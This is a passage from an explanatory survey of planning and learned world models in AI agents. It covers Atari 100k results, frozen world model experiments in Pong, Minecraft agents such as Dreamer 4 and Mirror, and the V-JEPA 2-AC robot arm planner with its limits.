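| LASER | no | 200 million | 431% | not reported |
| MuZero Reanalyze | yes | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

At 60 frames a second, 20 billion frames are more than ten years of continuous play, and 200 million are about 39 days. MuZero Reanalyze managed with the smaller amount by searching its old recordings again with the latest network, which produced better training targets from the same experience. It still needed far more practice than a person does.

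### Atari in under two hours

The standard low-data test, Atari 100k, allows an agent 100,000 interactions with each of 26 games. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) describes the usual protocol. Each chosen action lasts four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames, or about 1 hour 51 minutes of play, which is one five-hundredth of what MuZero Reanalyze used. The network typically receives the last four frames in grey at 84 by 84 pixels, a total of 28,224 numbers. This is far more than the eleven values in the delivery problem, but someone has still reduced the world to a small flat picture and at most 18 joystick actions.

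Raw scores differ too much between games to average, so researchers use the *human-normalised score*:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) notes that the human reference can be an average player or the best one on record. Atari 100k uses an average player, so a score of 1 does not mean expert play. In Pong, a table-tennis game that ends when one side has 21 points, the usual reference scores are −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human. An agent that loses by an average of 5.5 points gets (−5.5 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7), or 0.43. An agent that always wins 21–0 gets only 1.18.

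Other games have almost no limit on the score. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5. An agent that reaches 400 points gets a normalised score of 13.8, which alone adds 0.53 to its mean over all 26 games. The mean can therefore look superhuman even when the agent plays many games badly. The median is less sensitive to games like Breakout. Many recent papers instead use the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest.

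MuZero did poorly under these limits, with a mean of about 0.6 and a median of about 0.2. Weirui Ye and colleagues reported those figures in 2021, when they introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero with three changes. An Atari game can go seconds without a change in the score, and MuZero's model learns little from those stretches. First, EfficientZero also trains the model so that the hidden state it predicts for the next frame matches the one it computes when that frame arrives, so it learns from every frame. Second, the model predicts the total reward over a few steps, so it doesn't have to get the exact timing of each point right. Third, EfficientZero corrects the value targets taken from old recordings of an earlier, weaker version of the agent playing.

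EfficientZero reached a mean score of about 1.9 and a median of about 1.1, so it beat the human reference in at least half of the games. In 2024, Shengjie Wang and colleagues raised these scores to about 2.4 and 1.3 with EfficientZero V2. It also handles continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, by searching over a small sample of possible actions. The search repeatedly drops the less promising actions and gives the remaining simulations to the rest. For older recordings, EfficientZero V2 takes the value targets from a new search.

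A record for 2025 and 2026 is hard to identify because papers report different statistics and allow different amounts of computation. TWISTER, a 2025 agent that trains inside its own world model and does not search during play, reached a mean of about 1.6. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) reports an interquartile mean of 0.96 for an agent that neither searches nor has a world model of the usual kind. Neither result appears to be a large advance on EfficientZero V2, though an interquartile mean cannot be compared directly with an ordinary mean.

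The two-hour limit covers only the time the agent spends playing. It can train on recordings of that play many times, and may spend far longer doing so than it spent playing. That is a sensible trade for a robot, because practice is slow and costs more than computation. But the comparison with human learning isn't straightforward in either direction, because a person who tries Breakout for the first time already knows that balls bounce off walls, while the network starts with no knowledge.

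### Whether planning explains the gains

Earlier experiments on MuZero by Schrittwieser and colleagues make it less clear that EfficientZero learns quickly because it plans. In Go, a fully trained MuZero kept improving as its search time increased to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, performance improved only slightly with more search and levelled off at about 100 simulations. MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which amounts to taking the action the network rates highest. Apparently, training had already built most of the benefit of search into the network, and errors in the learned model probably limited the benefit of looking further ahead.

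Search during training mattered more. In Ms. Pac-Man, networks trained with more simulations per move did clearly better. Even six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough for rapid learning. The team also replaced MuZero's training with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action directly and needs no search. This version learned more slowly and reached a much lower score. But these comparisons covered only one game, and the search-free method was the best available in 2019. All these agents also had far more than two hours of experience.

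In 2023, Max Schwarzer and colleagues introduced a better search-free agent, BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"). It reached a mean score of about 2.2 and a median of about 0.9 on Atari 100k. The mean is close to that of EfficientZero V2, but the median is clearly lower. BBF estimates the value of each action from the screen image in one pass through a network and normally picks the best, without simulating sequences of actions.

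Feigenbaum and colleagues list what makes BBF work. Its network has about 39 million parameters, many more than earlier agents of this type. It makes up to eight training updates per interaction, 32 times as many as the original deep Q-network, which made one every four interactions. Frequent updates on so little data can make a network fit that data too closely, so BBF periodically resets some layers and keeps the weights small. It also learns to predict its own internal representation of future frames.

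That last ingredient resembles the first of EfficientZero's changes, the one whose removal hurt it most. Both agents learn to predict what comes next, but BBF uses the prediction only to build a better internal picture of the game. This makes prediction a more likely explanation than tree search for the fast learning.

A larger network alone does not guarantee a better score. Feigenbaum and colleagues reran BBF with two updates per interaction to save computation, and it got an interquartile mean of 0.84. When they made the network about five times larger without other changes, the score fell to 0.72. Their own agent, which averages the estimates of five separate BBF networks, reached 0.96 and beat the single BBF in 15 of 26 games, but it needed about eight times as much computing time. The modest gain came from better use of the same data, without any search.

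*NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern over a wider range of tasks. Its agent has no planner. It learns action values and also predicts the next observation and the reward over the next few steps. Across 87 environments, including the 26 Atari games and a set of simulated robots, its results were competitive with or better than those of leading agents that use world models, and it took much less time to train.

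Further evidence comes from agents that learn "in imagination", that is, from play generated by their own world model. DreamerV3 is the best known of these. If these agents succeed because their world models simulate the game accurately, those models should also be useful to another learner. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested this with five agents. They trained each agent on Pong as usual, froze its world model, and trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside that model. The new policy then played the real game, in which a complete defeat scores −21.

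| Agent | Original policy in real Pong | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of these agents had almost mastered Pong, but a new policy could not learn the game from any of their models. When a policy other than the agent's own controlled the paddle, the models generated games in which the ball vanished, reversed direction for no reason or passed through the paddle. For each of the four agents the team had the resources to test across all 26 Atari games, new policies trained in the frozen model did worse than the original in at least 22 games.

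This seems to contradict a common view that Atari is easy to model. Burchi and Timofte (2025) write in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* that world models have no difficulty with Atari's simple images and begin to miss important details only in richer games. Both observations can be right, because a model may redraw a Pong frame almost perfectly and still go wrong after dozens of imagined steps, especially when the paddle does things the original agent never did. The ball covers only a few pixels, so misplacing it can ruin the game while barely affecting the average accuracy of the image.

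Lu and colleagues suggest that the model in such an agent works more as a source of extra practice, close to what the agent is already doing, than as a simulator. Continued play in the real game keeps correcting the model, so it never has to be right about the whole game. Their test of this idea gave mixed results. Freezing the model partway through training harmed DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, had a weaker effect on TWISTER and did not harm Simulus. Each of the original agents came from a single training run, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but the drops in Pong are too large and consistent to be due to chance.

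The team partly repaired the models by using an image tool to mark the ball in each recorded frame and penalising errors there more heavily during training. In a separate test with a common training procedure, new policies learned from DIAMOND's model improved from −9.6 to −1.0, and those from DreamerV3's improved from −19.2 to −13.4. Those from STORM's did not improve. The improvement depended on a person knowing that the ball matters, which is the kind of knowledge that someone writing a PDDL file supplies.

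None of these experiments removes only the tree search from EfficientZero V2, so they don't show how much the search contributes with two hours of data. Lu and colleagues' agents don't search a tree during play, but their world models may also be worse or better than EfficientZero's. Search may well account for part of EfficientZero V2's higher median, but BBF shows that an agent can learn most of these games quickly without planning. The case for planning is much stronger in Go and chess, where one move can decide the game many turns later and extra search keeps improving play.

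Monte Carlo tree search is hard to speed up on modern hardware because each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones, and the program must keep the whole tree in memory. Oren and colleagues developed a replacement that follows many simulated sequences in parallel. In their tests, it trained better policies than a popular modern form of tree search. Such methods could reduce the computation needed to produce training targets through planning, even for agents that hardly need planning once they have learned the game.

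### A goal fixed before training

Unlike STRIPS, AlphaZero and the Atari agents cannot take a new goal at run time, because their goal is the reward used in training (a win in chess or points in Atari). Suppose someone wants AlphaZero to lose as quickly as possible. The rules would still produce the correct positions, and a programmer could reverse the final result by changing its sign. But the network would still guide the search toward strong moves, and it has learned to play against an opponent who is trying to win. AlphaZero would need new training games to play well under the new goal.

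MuZero is even more closely tied to its goal, because its model learns only what helps to predict reward, value and good moves. This makes the model efficient but harder to reuse for a new goal. If someone asked an agent trained on Ms. Pac-Man to stay in the top left corner, its hidden state might not contain the character's position in a usable form. A model that predicts the whole screen would keep more of the information a new goal might need.

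Researchers sometimes train an agent on a reward that differs from the score they use to judge it. For many Atari agents, they reduce every reward to −1, 0 or +1 so that games with large scores do not unbalance the training. A target worth 10 points then counts the same as one worth 400, although the final test uses the real score. This works well in practice, but an agent can learn to collect many small rewards when a few large ones would be worth more.

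Nobody gives these agents subgoals, but the game designers supplied something similar through scoring. Ms. Pac-Man awards points for every dot, so the agent gets evidence of progress many times a minute. Agents have much more trouble when they must go a long time without points. In Freeway, a chicken must cross a whole road of traffic to earn its first point, and Lu and colleagues found that several policies never managed it. In Private Eye, a detective game with many scenes, policies collected the small reward in the opening scene and got no further. The Atari 100k selection contains few such games because its creators left out those that need advanced exploration or memory. Its results therefore probably overstate how well these agents would pursue a goal that gives no feedback along the way.

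### One network for many games

AlphaZero mastered three board games with one learning method, and *Learning to Play* calls it the first program to be both general and strong. The method is general, but Silver and colleagues trained a new network for each game, and a network trained for Go cannot play chess. The Atari results so far also come from separately trained agents, one for each of the 26 games.

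A single network for all the games is hard to train. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) first trained one network on eight Atari games using UniZero, a planner descended from MuZero. The network soon mastered Pong, but in Seaquest, a more complicated submarine game, its performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Training on each game changed the shared weights in a different direction, and the easy games had more influence. Over time, many units in the network stopped responding, which left it less able to learn the difficult games.

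To reduce interference between games, ScaleZero divides parts of the network into "experts". A small routing component sends each input to only a few of them, so different games can rely on different parts of the network. The table gives the human-normalised scores on the 26 games of Atari 100k.

| Agent | Networks | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniZero, trained per game | 26 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
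| UniZero, all games together | 1 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| ScaleZero, all games together | 1 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

Pu and colleagues' conclusion that one network can match a set of specialists holds for the specialists they chose, but those were weak. ScaleZero's mean of 0.39 is about a sixth of what EfficientZero V2 achieved with separate networks, and its median was lower than with separate training. In half of the games, ScaleZero covered no more than about 16 per cent of the distance between random play and an average human. The design also worked on other kinds of task. A ScaleZero network trained on 18 simulated control tasks averaged 770 out of 1,000, compared with 787 for 18 separate agents, and another roughly equalled separate agents on four text adventures.

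Recorded play makes the problem easier. In 2022 Kuang-Huei Lee and colleagues trained one network on the recorded games of other agents, and it played up to 46 Atari games at close to human level. The network did not have to learn the games from scratch, because the agents that made the recordings had already learned them through a great deal of practice.

Another approach uses vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, so one model can attempt any game it is shown. *AtariBench* (2026) compared several of them with small networks, each trained by reward on a single game, in runs of 30 seconds. The specialised networks came first in 14 of 16 games, with an average rank of 1.19. These networks do no planning either. For fast games with a fixed score, long training on one game still works better than broad knowledge, but only the vision-language models could take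 a different goal without new training.

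## Minecraft from recorded play

Most Atari agents learn by playing the game themselves. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind trained an agent, Dreamer 4, to play Minecraft, a far larger game, entirely from recordings of people playing it. The agent did not interact with the game until it was tested, when it obtained a diamond in 0.7 per cent of attempts by following a list of intermediate steps that people had written.

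### Why a diamond is a hard goal

Minecraft is set in a three-dimensional world of blocks, which the player can break, collect and place. The game generates a new world for each attempt, so memorising a route does not help. Diamonds lie deep underground, and mining them takes at least an iron pickaxe. A player who starts with nothing must cut logs, turn them into planks and sticks, build a crafting table and make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone. With a stone pickaxe, the player can then mine iron ore, smelt it into ingots in a furnace and use the ingots to make an iron pickaxe.

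Experienced players take an average of 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025). The paper's agent sees only the screen image. Twenty times a second, it sets 23 controls on or off and picks one of 121 mouse movements, which allows about a billion combinations (2²³ × 121). With so many options at each step, a search through sequences of actions, like the one through delivery routes, would never reach a diamond.

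### DreamerV3 and live play

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the first program to obtain diamonds without human recordings or lessons of increasing difficulty. It learns in imagination, like the other agents that Lu and colleagues tested on Pong. Starting from moments in the agent's own play, the world model predicts what would happen over the next 15 steps if the policy chose the actions, and a value network estimates the rewards after that. Training then makes actions more likely if they led to a better result than expected. In the real game, the policy chooses each action without looking ahead.

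DreamerV3's model, unlike MuZero's, learns to reconstruct the screen image, and experiments showed that the agent's performance depends mainly on learning to reconstruct it. This was promising for learning from recordings, because a video contains images even if nobody recorded rewards.

DreamerV3 needed up to 100 million steps of live play, about 1,400 hours. The agent found at least one diamond in all ten training runs, but at the end of training it obtained one in only 0.4 per cent of episodes. Hafner and colleagues made the task easier by letting the agent craft an item with a single action, break blocks faster than a normal player and receive its inventory as a list of numbers. It also earned a reward for each of twelve milestones, from the first log to the diamond.

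### Dreamer 4's three training phases

Dreamer 4 learned without live play, a setup its developers call the offline diamond challenge. They chose it because a half-trained robot can do damage while it practises. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recordings that OpenAI had paid players to make. The recordings include the video, every key press and mouse movement, and a log of events such as crafting a tool.

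In the first phase, Dreamer 4 learns to predict video. One network compresses each frame into a compact representation, and a larger one predicts the next representation from earlier frames and actions. For training, the program mixes each true representation with random noise:

(1 − τ) × noise + τ × true representation

The network learns to recover a clean representation from a mixture of that representation and noise, where τ = 0 is pure noise and τ = 1 is fully clean. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and removes it in four steps, while similar models typically need 64 or more. The model generates 21 frames a second on one graphics processor, slightly faster than the game runs.

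The second phase adds a policy and a reward predictor. The developers used the event logs to mark where players completed any of 20 tasks, such as mining a log. Given the current task, the network learns to predict the player's next action and whether a reward follows. The video prediction has no access to the task. If it did, the model might learn that players looking for iron soon find it, and predict that iron will appear whatever the agent does.

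The third phase is reinforcement learning inside the world model, without access to the game. Each imagined sequence starts from a recorded moment. The policy chooses actions, the frozen world model generates the resulting frames, and the reward predictor scores them. Training makes the chosen actions more likely if the total reward is higher than the value estimate, and less likely if it is lower. The size of the difference has no effect, so tasks with large returns do not dominate the others. A penalty keeps the policy close to the human play it learned to imitate.

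All the search therefore takes place during training. When Dreamer 4 plays the real game, its policy turns the recent frames and the current task directly into an action. MuZero tries out alternatives in its world model before every move, but Dreamer 4 does not.

This success contrasts with the Pong experiments by Lu and colleagues, in which new policies trained inside frozen world models could not play the real game. Dreamer 4's policy had an easier start because it began by imitating people. It also stayed close to what they do, so the world model only had to be accurate for fairly ordinary play. The world model may also be better. When a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, they completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model.

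### Seven diamonds in a thousand episodes

The test consisted of 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item. "Prompts" means that the agent received a sequence of intermediate tasks.

| Agent | Prompts | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
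| VPT, without live play | no | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation only | no | 33.8 | 8.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| World model and imitation | no | 77.3 | 38.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Imitation only | yes | 86.5 | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 and imitation | yes | 94.1 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| World model and imitation | yes | 97.3 | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | yes | 96.6 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

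Dreamer 4 succeeded in over 90 per cent of episodes at every milestone up to the stone pickaxe. It made an iron pickaxe in 290 episodes but found a diamond in only seven. One likely reason is a shortage of examples. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided most of the recordings used to train Dreamer 4 into subgoals and found 153 hours of footage for cobblestone but 9.5 hours for diamonds. Lack of time does not explain the result, because successful episodes reached the iron pickaxe after an average of 13 minutes.

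Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 had trained on far more data than Dreamer 4. Even after further training on the Minecraft recordings, it did worse than the agent with a world model did before practising in imagination. Learning to predict Minecraft video apparently prepared an agent better than broad knowledge of text and images. Practice in imagination then raised the agent's success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent, and only the agent with this practice obtained diamonds.

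### What "100 times less data" compares

Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 did much better than VPT (Video PreTraining), a Minecraft agent OpenAI introduced in 2022, while using 100 times less data. OpenAI used about 2,500 hours of recordings from paid players to train a network to infer which keys a player is pressing. This network then added actions to 270,000 hours of web video, and VPT learned to imitate the players in them. The comparison is therefore between Dreamer 4's roughly 2,500 hours with the true actions and VPT's 270,000 hours with inferred ones.

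This comparison leaves out a stronger version of VPT, which obtained diamonds and even diamond pickaxes after a further 194,000 hours of live play. The world model also explains only part of Dreamer 4's lead. An agent that only imitated the paid players, without a world model or prompts, made a wooden pickaxe in about a third of episodes, while VPT never made one.

Dreamer 4 learns from recordings that amount to 106 days of continuous play, more than a thousand times what Atari 100k allows and nearly twice what DreamerV3 used. It trains without interacting with the game, which matters for a robot, but it still uses a lot of data.

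### People supplied the route

During the test, Dreamer 4 received a fixed sequence of 25 prompts rather than just the goal of getting a diamond, and only the last prompt mentions diamonds. Each prompt has a count, and the first steps are to mine 10 logs, craft 20 planks, craft a crafting table, place it, and craft 4 sticks. The sequence has the agent build a crafting table three times, presumably because returning to an old one would be harder.

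A classical planner could work out such a list almost instantly if someone wrote the crafting recipes in PDDL. Dreamer 4's contribution was to carry out each step from a screen image in an unfamiliar landscape, which a classical planner cannot do.

With a world model and imitation, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 16.9 per cent of episodes when given the list of prompts, and in 0.1 per cent without it. This gain was larger than the one from practice in imagination. Hafner and colleagues did not report results for the finished agent without prompts, but it would probably have struggled too.

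The way Dreamer 4 discounts future rewards helps explain why. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.997, so a reward one minute away, or 1,200 steps, keeps 2.7 per cent of its value, and one 20 minutes away keeps practically nothing. An agent rewarded only for the diamond would therefore learn almost nothing about what to do with the first tree. Rewards for nearby tasks avoid this problem, but someone has to choose the tasks. V-JEPA 2-AC, a model that controls a robot arm, also received subgoals. Hafner and his co-authors list discovering such goals automatically as future work.

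### Learning actions from mostly unlabelled video

The web contains a vast amount of video with no record of the keys pressed. To test whether a world model could learn from such video, Hafner and colleagues trained models on all 2,541 hours of video but included the actions for only some of them. They measured how accurately each model predicted the next 16 frames after a given series of actions, on a scale where 0 per cent matches a model trained without actions and 100 per cent matches one trained with all of them.

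| Actions available | Pixel accuracy (PSNR) | Structural similarity (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |

A model can thus learn how the world looks and changes from video alone, and needs relatively few labelled hours to learn what each key does. Knowledge of the keys also transferred to new surroundings. Another model had action labels for the Overworld, where the game begins, but not for the Nether and the End, two dimensions with different landscapes and blocks. It still scored 76 per cent for pixel accuracy and 80 per cent for structural similarity in those two dimensions. But it had seen unlabelled video of both, and an earlier model that had never seen the Nether predicted it poorly.

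These experiments tested predictions over less than a second, not success in the game. The agent that found diamonds learned from recordings in which all the actions were labelled, so it is still unclear how well an agent would play if only 100 hours of its training recordings had action labels.

The world model also takes in only the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. That is six times as long as the memory of the best earlier Minecraft model, but less than a hundredth of a 20-minute trip to a diamond. If the agent turns away from a cave for more than 9.6 seconds, the model has no record of what the cave looked like. The model also sometimes changes the items in the inventory. The policy draws on the same few seconds, so the prompts probably substitute in part for memory by indicating how far the agent has come.

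### A higher diamond rate with supplied subgoals

In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues reported a diamond rate of 5.5 per cent for Mirror, an agent from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One of its networks, which began as a general video model, generates the next 1.6 seconds of video that a skilled player might produce. Another infers which keys and mouse movements would lead to those images. After acting, the agent makes a new plan from what is actually on the screen. Mirror therefore plans at run time, but it generates one possible future and tries to follow it instead of comparing several.

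The rate corresponds to seven diamonds in 128 episodes. The improvement on Dreamer 4 is too large to be due to chance, but with so few episodes the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. Mirror also had the benefit of a video model already trained on far more than Minecraft.

Mirror still needs subgoals, which a hand-written program supplies. The program reads the agent's inventory, works backward from the diamond through the recipes and selects the first missing item. The General Problem Solver similarly turned unmet conditions into subgoals. For tasks of three to five minutes, Mirror did not need this program once its video network had trained on recordings of people doing the task. It found a cave in 9 of 11 worlds and made a waterfall in 4, but never built an animal pen or a village house.

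In another version, the network that chooses the actions learned without human key presses. It tried to follow the imagined video and was trained on the results of its own actions, so even failed attempts provided data on what each key does. After 140 hours of live play, it made an iron pickaxe in 15.6 per cent of episodes but found no diamonds.

### Agents that found their own route

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four language-model agents one final goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, and no subgoals. Defeating the dragon takes many more steps than obtaining a diamond. The agents divided up the work themselves and had diamonds within two hours. They killed the dragon after 27 hours, by which time they had died 605 times and written 2,783 short programs to control their characters.

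The result is not directly comparable with Dreamer 4's. Instead of playing from screen images, these agents used a software library that gave them the exact positions of nearby blocks, including those behind solid rock, and a path-finding program steered them around obstacles. They played on the Easy setting and made only one run, so their success rate is unknown. Faldor and colleagues mention another project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent defeated the dragon using 37 ready-made tools.

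Dreamer 4 and Mirror were given the route but had to see and steer for themselves. The Gemini agents had help with both but came up with their own route. They may not have discovered it, though, because Gemini's training data contained a great deal about Minecraft. The run shows that the agents could turn this knowledge into a working plan and follow it for more than a day, but not that they could discover such a route in a game they had never read about.

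## A robot arm given a picture of the goal

In 2025, researchers at Meta and the Canadian institute Mila used a learned world model to plan a real robot arm's movements while it worked, whereas Dreamer 4 does all its searching during training, in a game. Their system, V-JEPA 2-AC, receives a photograph of the finished task and searches for movements that should make the camera's view match it. It picked up and placed cups and boxes in two laboratories absent from its training data. But it plans only a short time ahead, so people had to supply extra photographs for tasks with several stages. Later experiments suggest that better predictions alone would not remove the need for them.

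### Training on video, then on a robot

Recordings of robots are far scarcer than ordinary video, so Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained their system in two stages. In the first, an encoder (a network that turns images into blocks of numbers) learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The training program hid parts of each clip, and a second network had to predict the encoder's representation of the hidden parts from the rest. Like MuZero's model, this network did not have to predict pixels, so it could ignore unpredictable details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. Yann LeCun, a co-author, had proposed this approach in 2022.

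In the second stage, the researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor on just under 62 hours of recordings in which people steered a robot arm by remote control. For each frame, seven numbers record the gripper's position, its orientation and how far it is open. An action is the change in those numbers from one frame to the next, a quarter of a second later. Given a frame and an action, the predictor learned to produce the encoder's representation of the next frame. The researchers also trained it to predict two frames in a row by feeding its first prediction back in, because errors build up when a planner chains predictions this way.

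The training used no rewards, task descriptions or notes on whether an attempt had succeeded. There was little recorded data from the arm, but the system as a whole was trained on more video than a person could watch in a century. Its input is also detailed, since the encoder turns each camera image into 360,448 numbers.

### How the planner chooses a movement

The planner looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

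E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here z represents the current camera image, z_g is the encoder's output for the goal photograph, and s is the state of the gripper. P is the representation the predictor outputs for the scene after T actions, where T is the planning horizon. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between P and z_g, so E measures how far the predicted future is from the goal. E serves as the value estimate, and lower values are better.

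An arm can move in endlessly many ways, so the program cannot list the possible actions as a delivery planner does. It uses the *cross-entropy method*, which narrows down a random sample in rounds:

1. Draw many candidate actions from a bell curve for each coordinate, centred at first on no movement.
2. Run each candidate through the predictor and calculate its distance from the goal.
3. Keep the best few, and reset the centre and width of each curve to match them.
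4. Repeat, and return the centre of the final curves.

Suppose the gripper has to move 6 cm to the right, and the first round draws movements of 7 cm and 2 cm to the left and 1, 4 and 8 cm to the right. If the predictor is accurate, the 4 cm and 8 cm movements end closest to the goal, each 2 cm away. The next round then draws from a narrower curve centred on 6 cm.

The arm carries out only the first action of the resulting plan. The camera then takes a new image, and the search starts again from that image. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. It limits the effect of a wrong prediction, because the next plan starts from what actually happened. In one test, the correct movement was 10 cm, but E was lowest at about 5 cm. With replanning, the arm can correct an error of that kind by taking an extra step.

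### Trials in two laboratories

Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms, a common research robot, with a single uncalibrated camera. They ran ten trials per task in each laboratory, varying details such as the object's position, and collected no training data there.

The researchers compared V-JEPA 2-AC with two alternatives, Octo and Cosmos. Octo is a *vision-language-action policy*, a network that learns from human demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. It also accepts a goal image in place of an instruction. It does not search or predict the results of its movements. Octo had already trained on more than a million robot recordings, and the researchers trained it further on the collection that V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours came from. They adapted Cosmos, a video generator, to predict the results of robot actions and used it with the same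 kind of search, but only in the second laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% | 60% | not reported |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% | 70% | not reported |
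| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

Each figure for both laboratories is based on 20 trials, so differences of 10 or 15 points mean little, but the gap between V-JEPA 2-AC and Octo on the cup is much too large to be chance. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded more often at placing the box than at just grasping it, which is odd because placing includes a grasp. The two tasks used different goal images, which may have affected the results more than the tasks' nominal difficulty.

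The search takes a lot of computation. V-JEPA 2-AC drew 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, so it predicted 8,000 outcomes before every movement. This took 16 seconds on one graphics card, even though it planned only one action ahead. A pick-and-place attempt has 18 actions, so it needs almost five minutes of computation. Cosmos, which generates full video, took four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates, or 72 minutes for the same attempt. More computing power would shorten both times, but on equal hardware, predicting representations was about 150 times as fast per candidate as generating video.

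### What people supplied

For reaching and grasping, V-JEPA 2-AC received one photograph of the goal. For pick-and-place it needed two more as subgoals, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. The program worked toward the first picture for four steps, the second for ten and the final one for four. This schedule was fixed, so the program moved on to the second picture after four steps even if the arm had not grasped the object. People had divided the task into these stages, much as they wrote Dreamer 4's sequence of prompts.

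A goal photograph is also awkward to provide, because someone must arrange the objects as they should end up and photograph them before the robot starts.

Assran and colleagues also had to position the camera by hand, trying several places until one worked for all their experiments. The position matters because the program has to infer from the image which way "left" or "forward" will move the gripper, often when the robot's base is out of view. The trials therefore show that the system can work in a new room, but not that it can work from any viewpoint.

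### How far ahead the search can guide an arm

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (September 2026), Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar investigated why planners of this kind need subgoals. They trained predictors on top of five existing encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1, and tested them on sixteen simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button.

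They first measured whether a model could distinguish good actions from random ones. At several points in a successful demonstration, they compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random sequences. The model predicted the result of each sequence and scored it by how close that result came to the view the expert reached some steps later. The *plannable range* is the largest distance to that later view at which, on average, at most 10 of the 100 random sequences scored better than the expert's.

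With a planning horizon of five steps, the plannable range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder, while the expert took 16 to 53 steps to complete the tasks. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but did not extend the range. With V-JEPA 2.1, training the predictor on sequences of five steps instead of one extended the range from five steps to ten, but longer sequences did not extend it further. The range rose to at least 20 steps, the longest distance in that test, when the planning horizon matched the distance to the target.

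Alrasheed and colleagues next replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome exactly, and kept the five-step horizon. The planner succeeded in 92 per cent of episodes when its targets were five steps ahead, but in only 41 per cent when they were twenty steps ahead. With the learned model, the success rates were 76 per cent at five steps and 40 per cent at twenty. The two planners measured distance differently, so the comparison is not exact, but a perfect model gave almost no advantage with the more distant targets.

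They then had the V-JEPA 2.1 planner complete whole tasks, with 20 episodes for each of the sixteen.

| Way of planning | Steps imagined | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first image only | 5 | image of the finished task | 23% |
| With a new image after every step | 5 | image of the finished task | 30% |
| With a new image after every step | 30 | image of the finished task | 47% |
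| With a new image after every step | 5 | expert subgoals five steps ahead | 76% |

The last three planners used the same amount of computation, so the one with the longer horizon had to consider fewer candidates. With six times the computation, it reached 52 per cent. Feedback from the camera helped little when the planner predicted only five steps ahead, because seeing the current state correctly is not enough to tell which of several short movements leads to a distant goal.

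The subgoals were not enough on their own. In a smaller comparison, a planner with the same kind of subgoals but an untrained predictor succeeded in 0.8 per cent of episodes. But the subgoals came from an expert's solution to the same episode the planner was attempting, which no robot would have in practice. The 76 per cent is best read as what the planner could achieve if something else supplied the route.

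These results come from simulation. On recordings of a real robot, the new predictors had a range of at most five steps. V-JEPA 2-AC favoured the recorded action when the target was one step ahead, but was close to chance when it was ten steps ahead. In that test the model did not control a robot, and the recordings differed from its training data. The study also leaves out models such as MuZero's, which learn a value estimate alongside their predictions.

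### Why distance to the goal misleads

The planners in these experiments rate a movement by how much closer it brings the current scene to the goal, but a good movement often does not make the scene look more like the goal. To take a cup from behind a box, an arm must first rise and go around the box, which can increase the distance to the goal. If the search ends before the detour brings the arm closer, the planner counts only the increase. In one drawer-closing test with a target twenty steps away, about three quarters of the random sequences scored better than the expert's.

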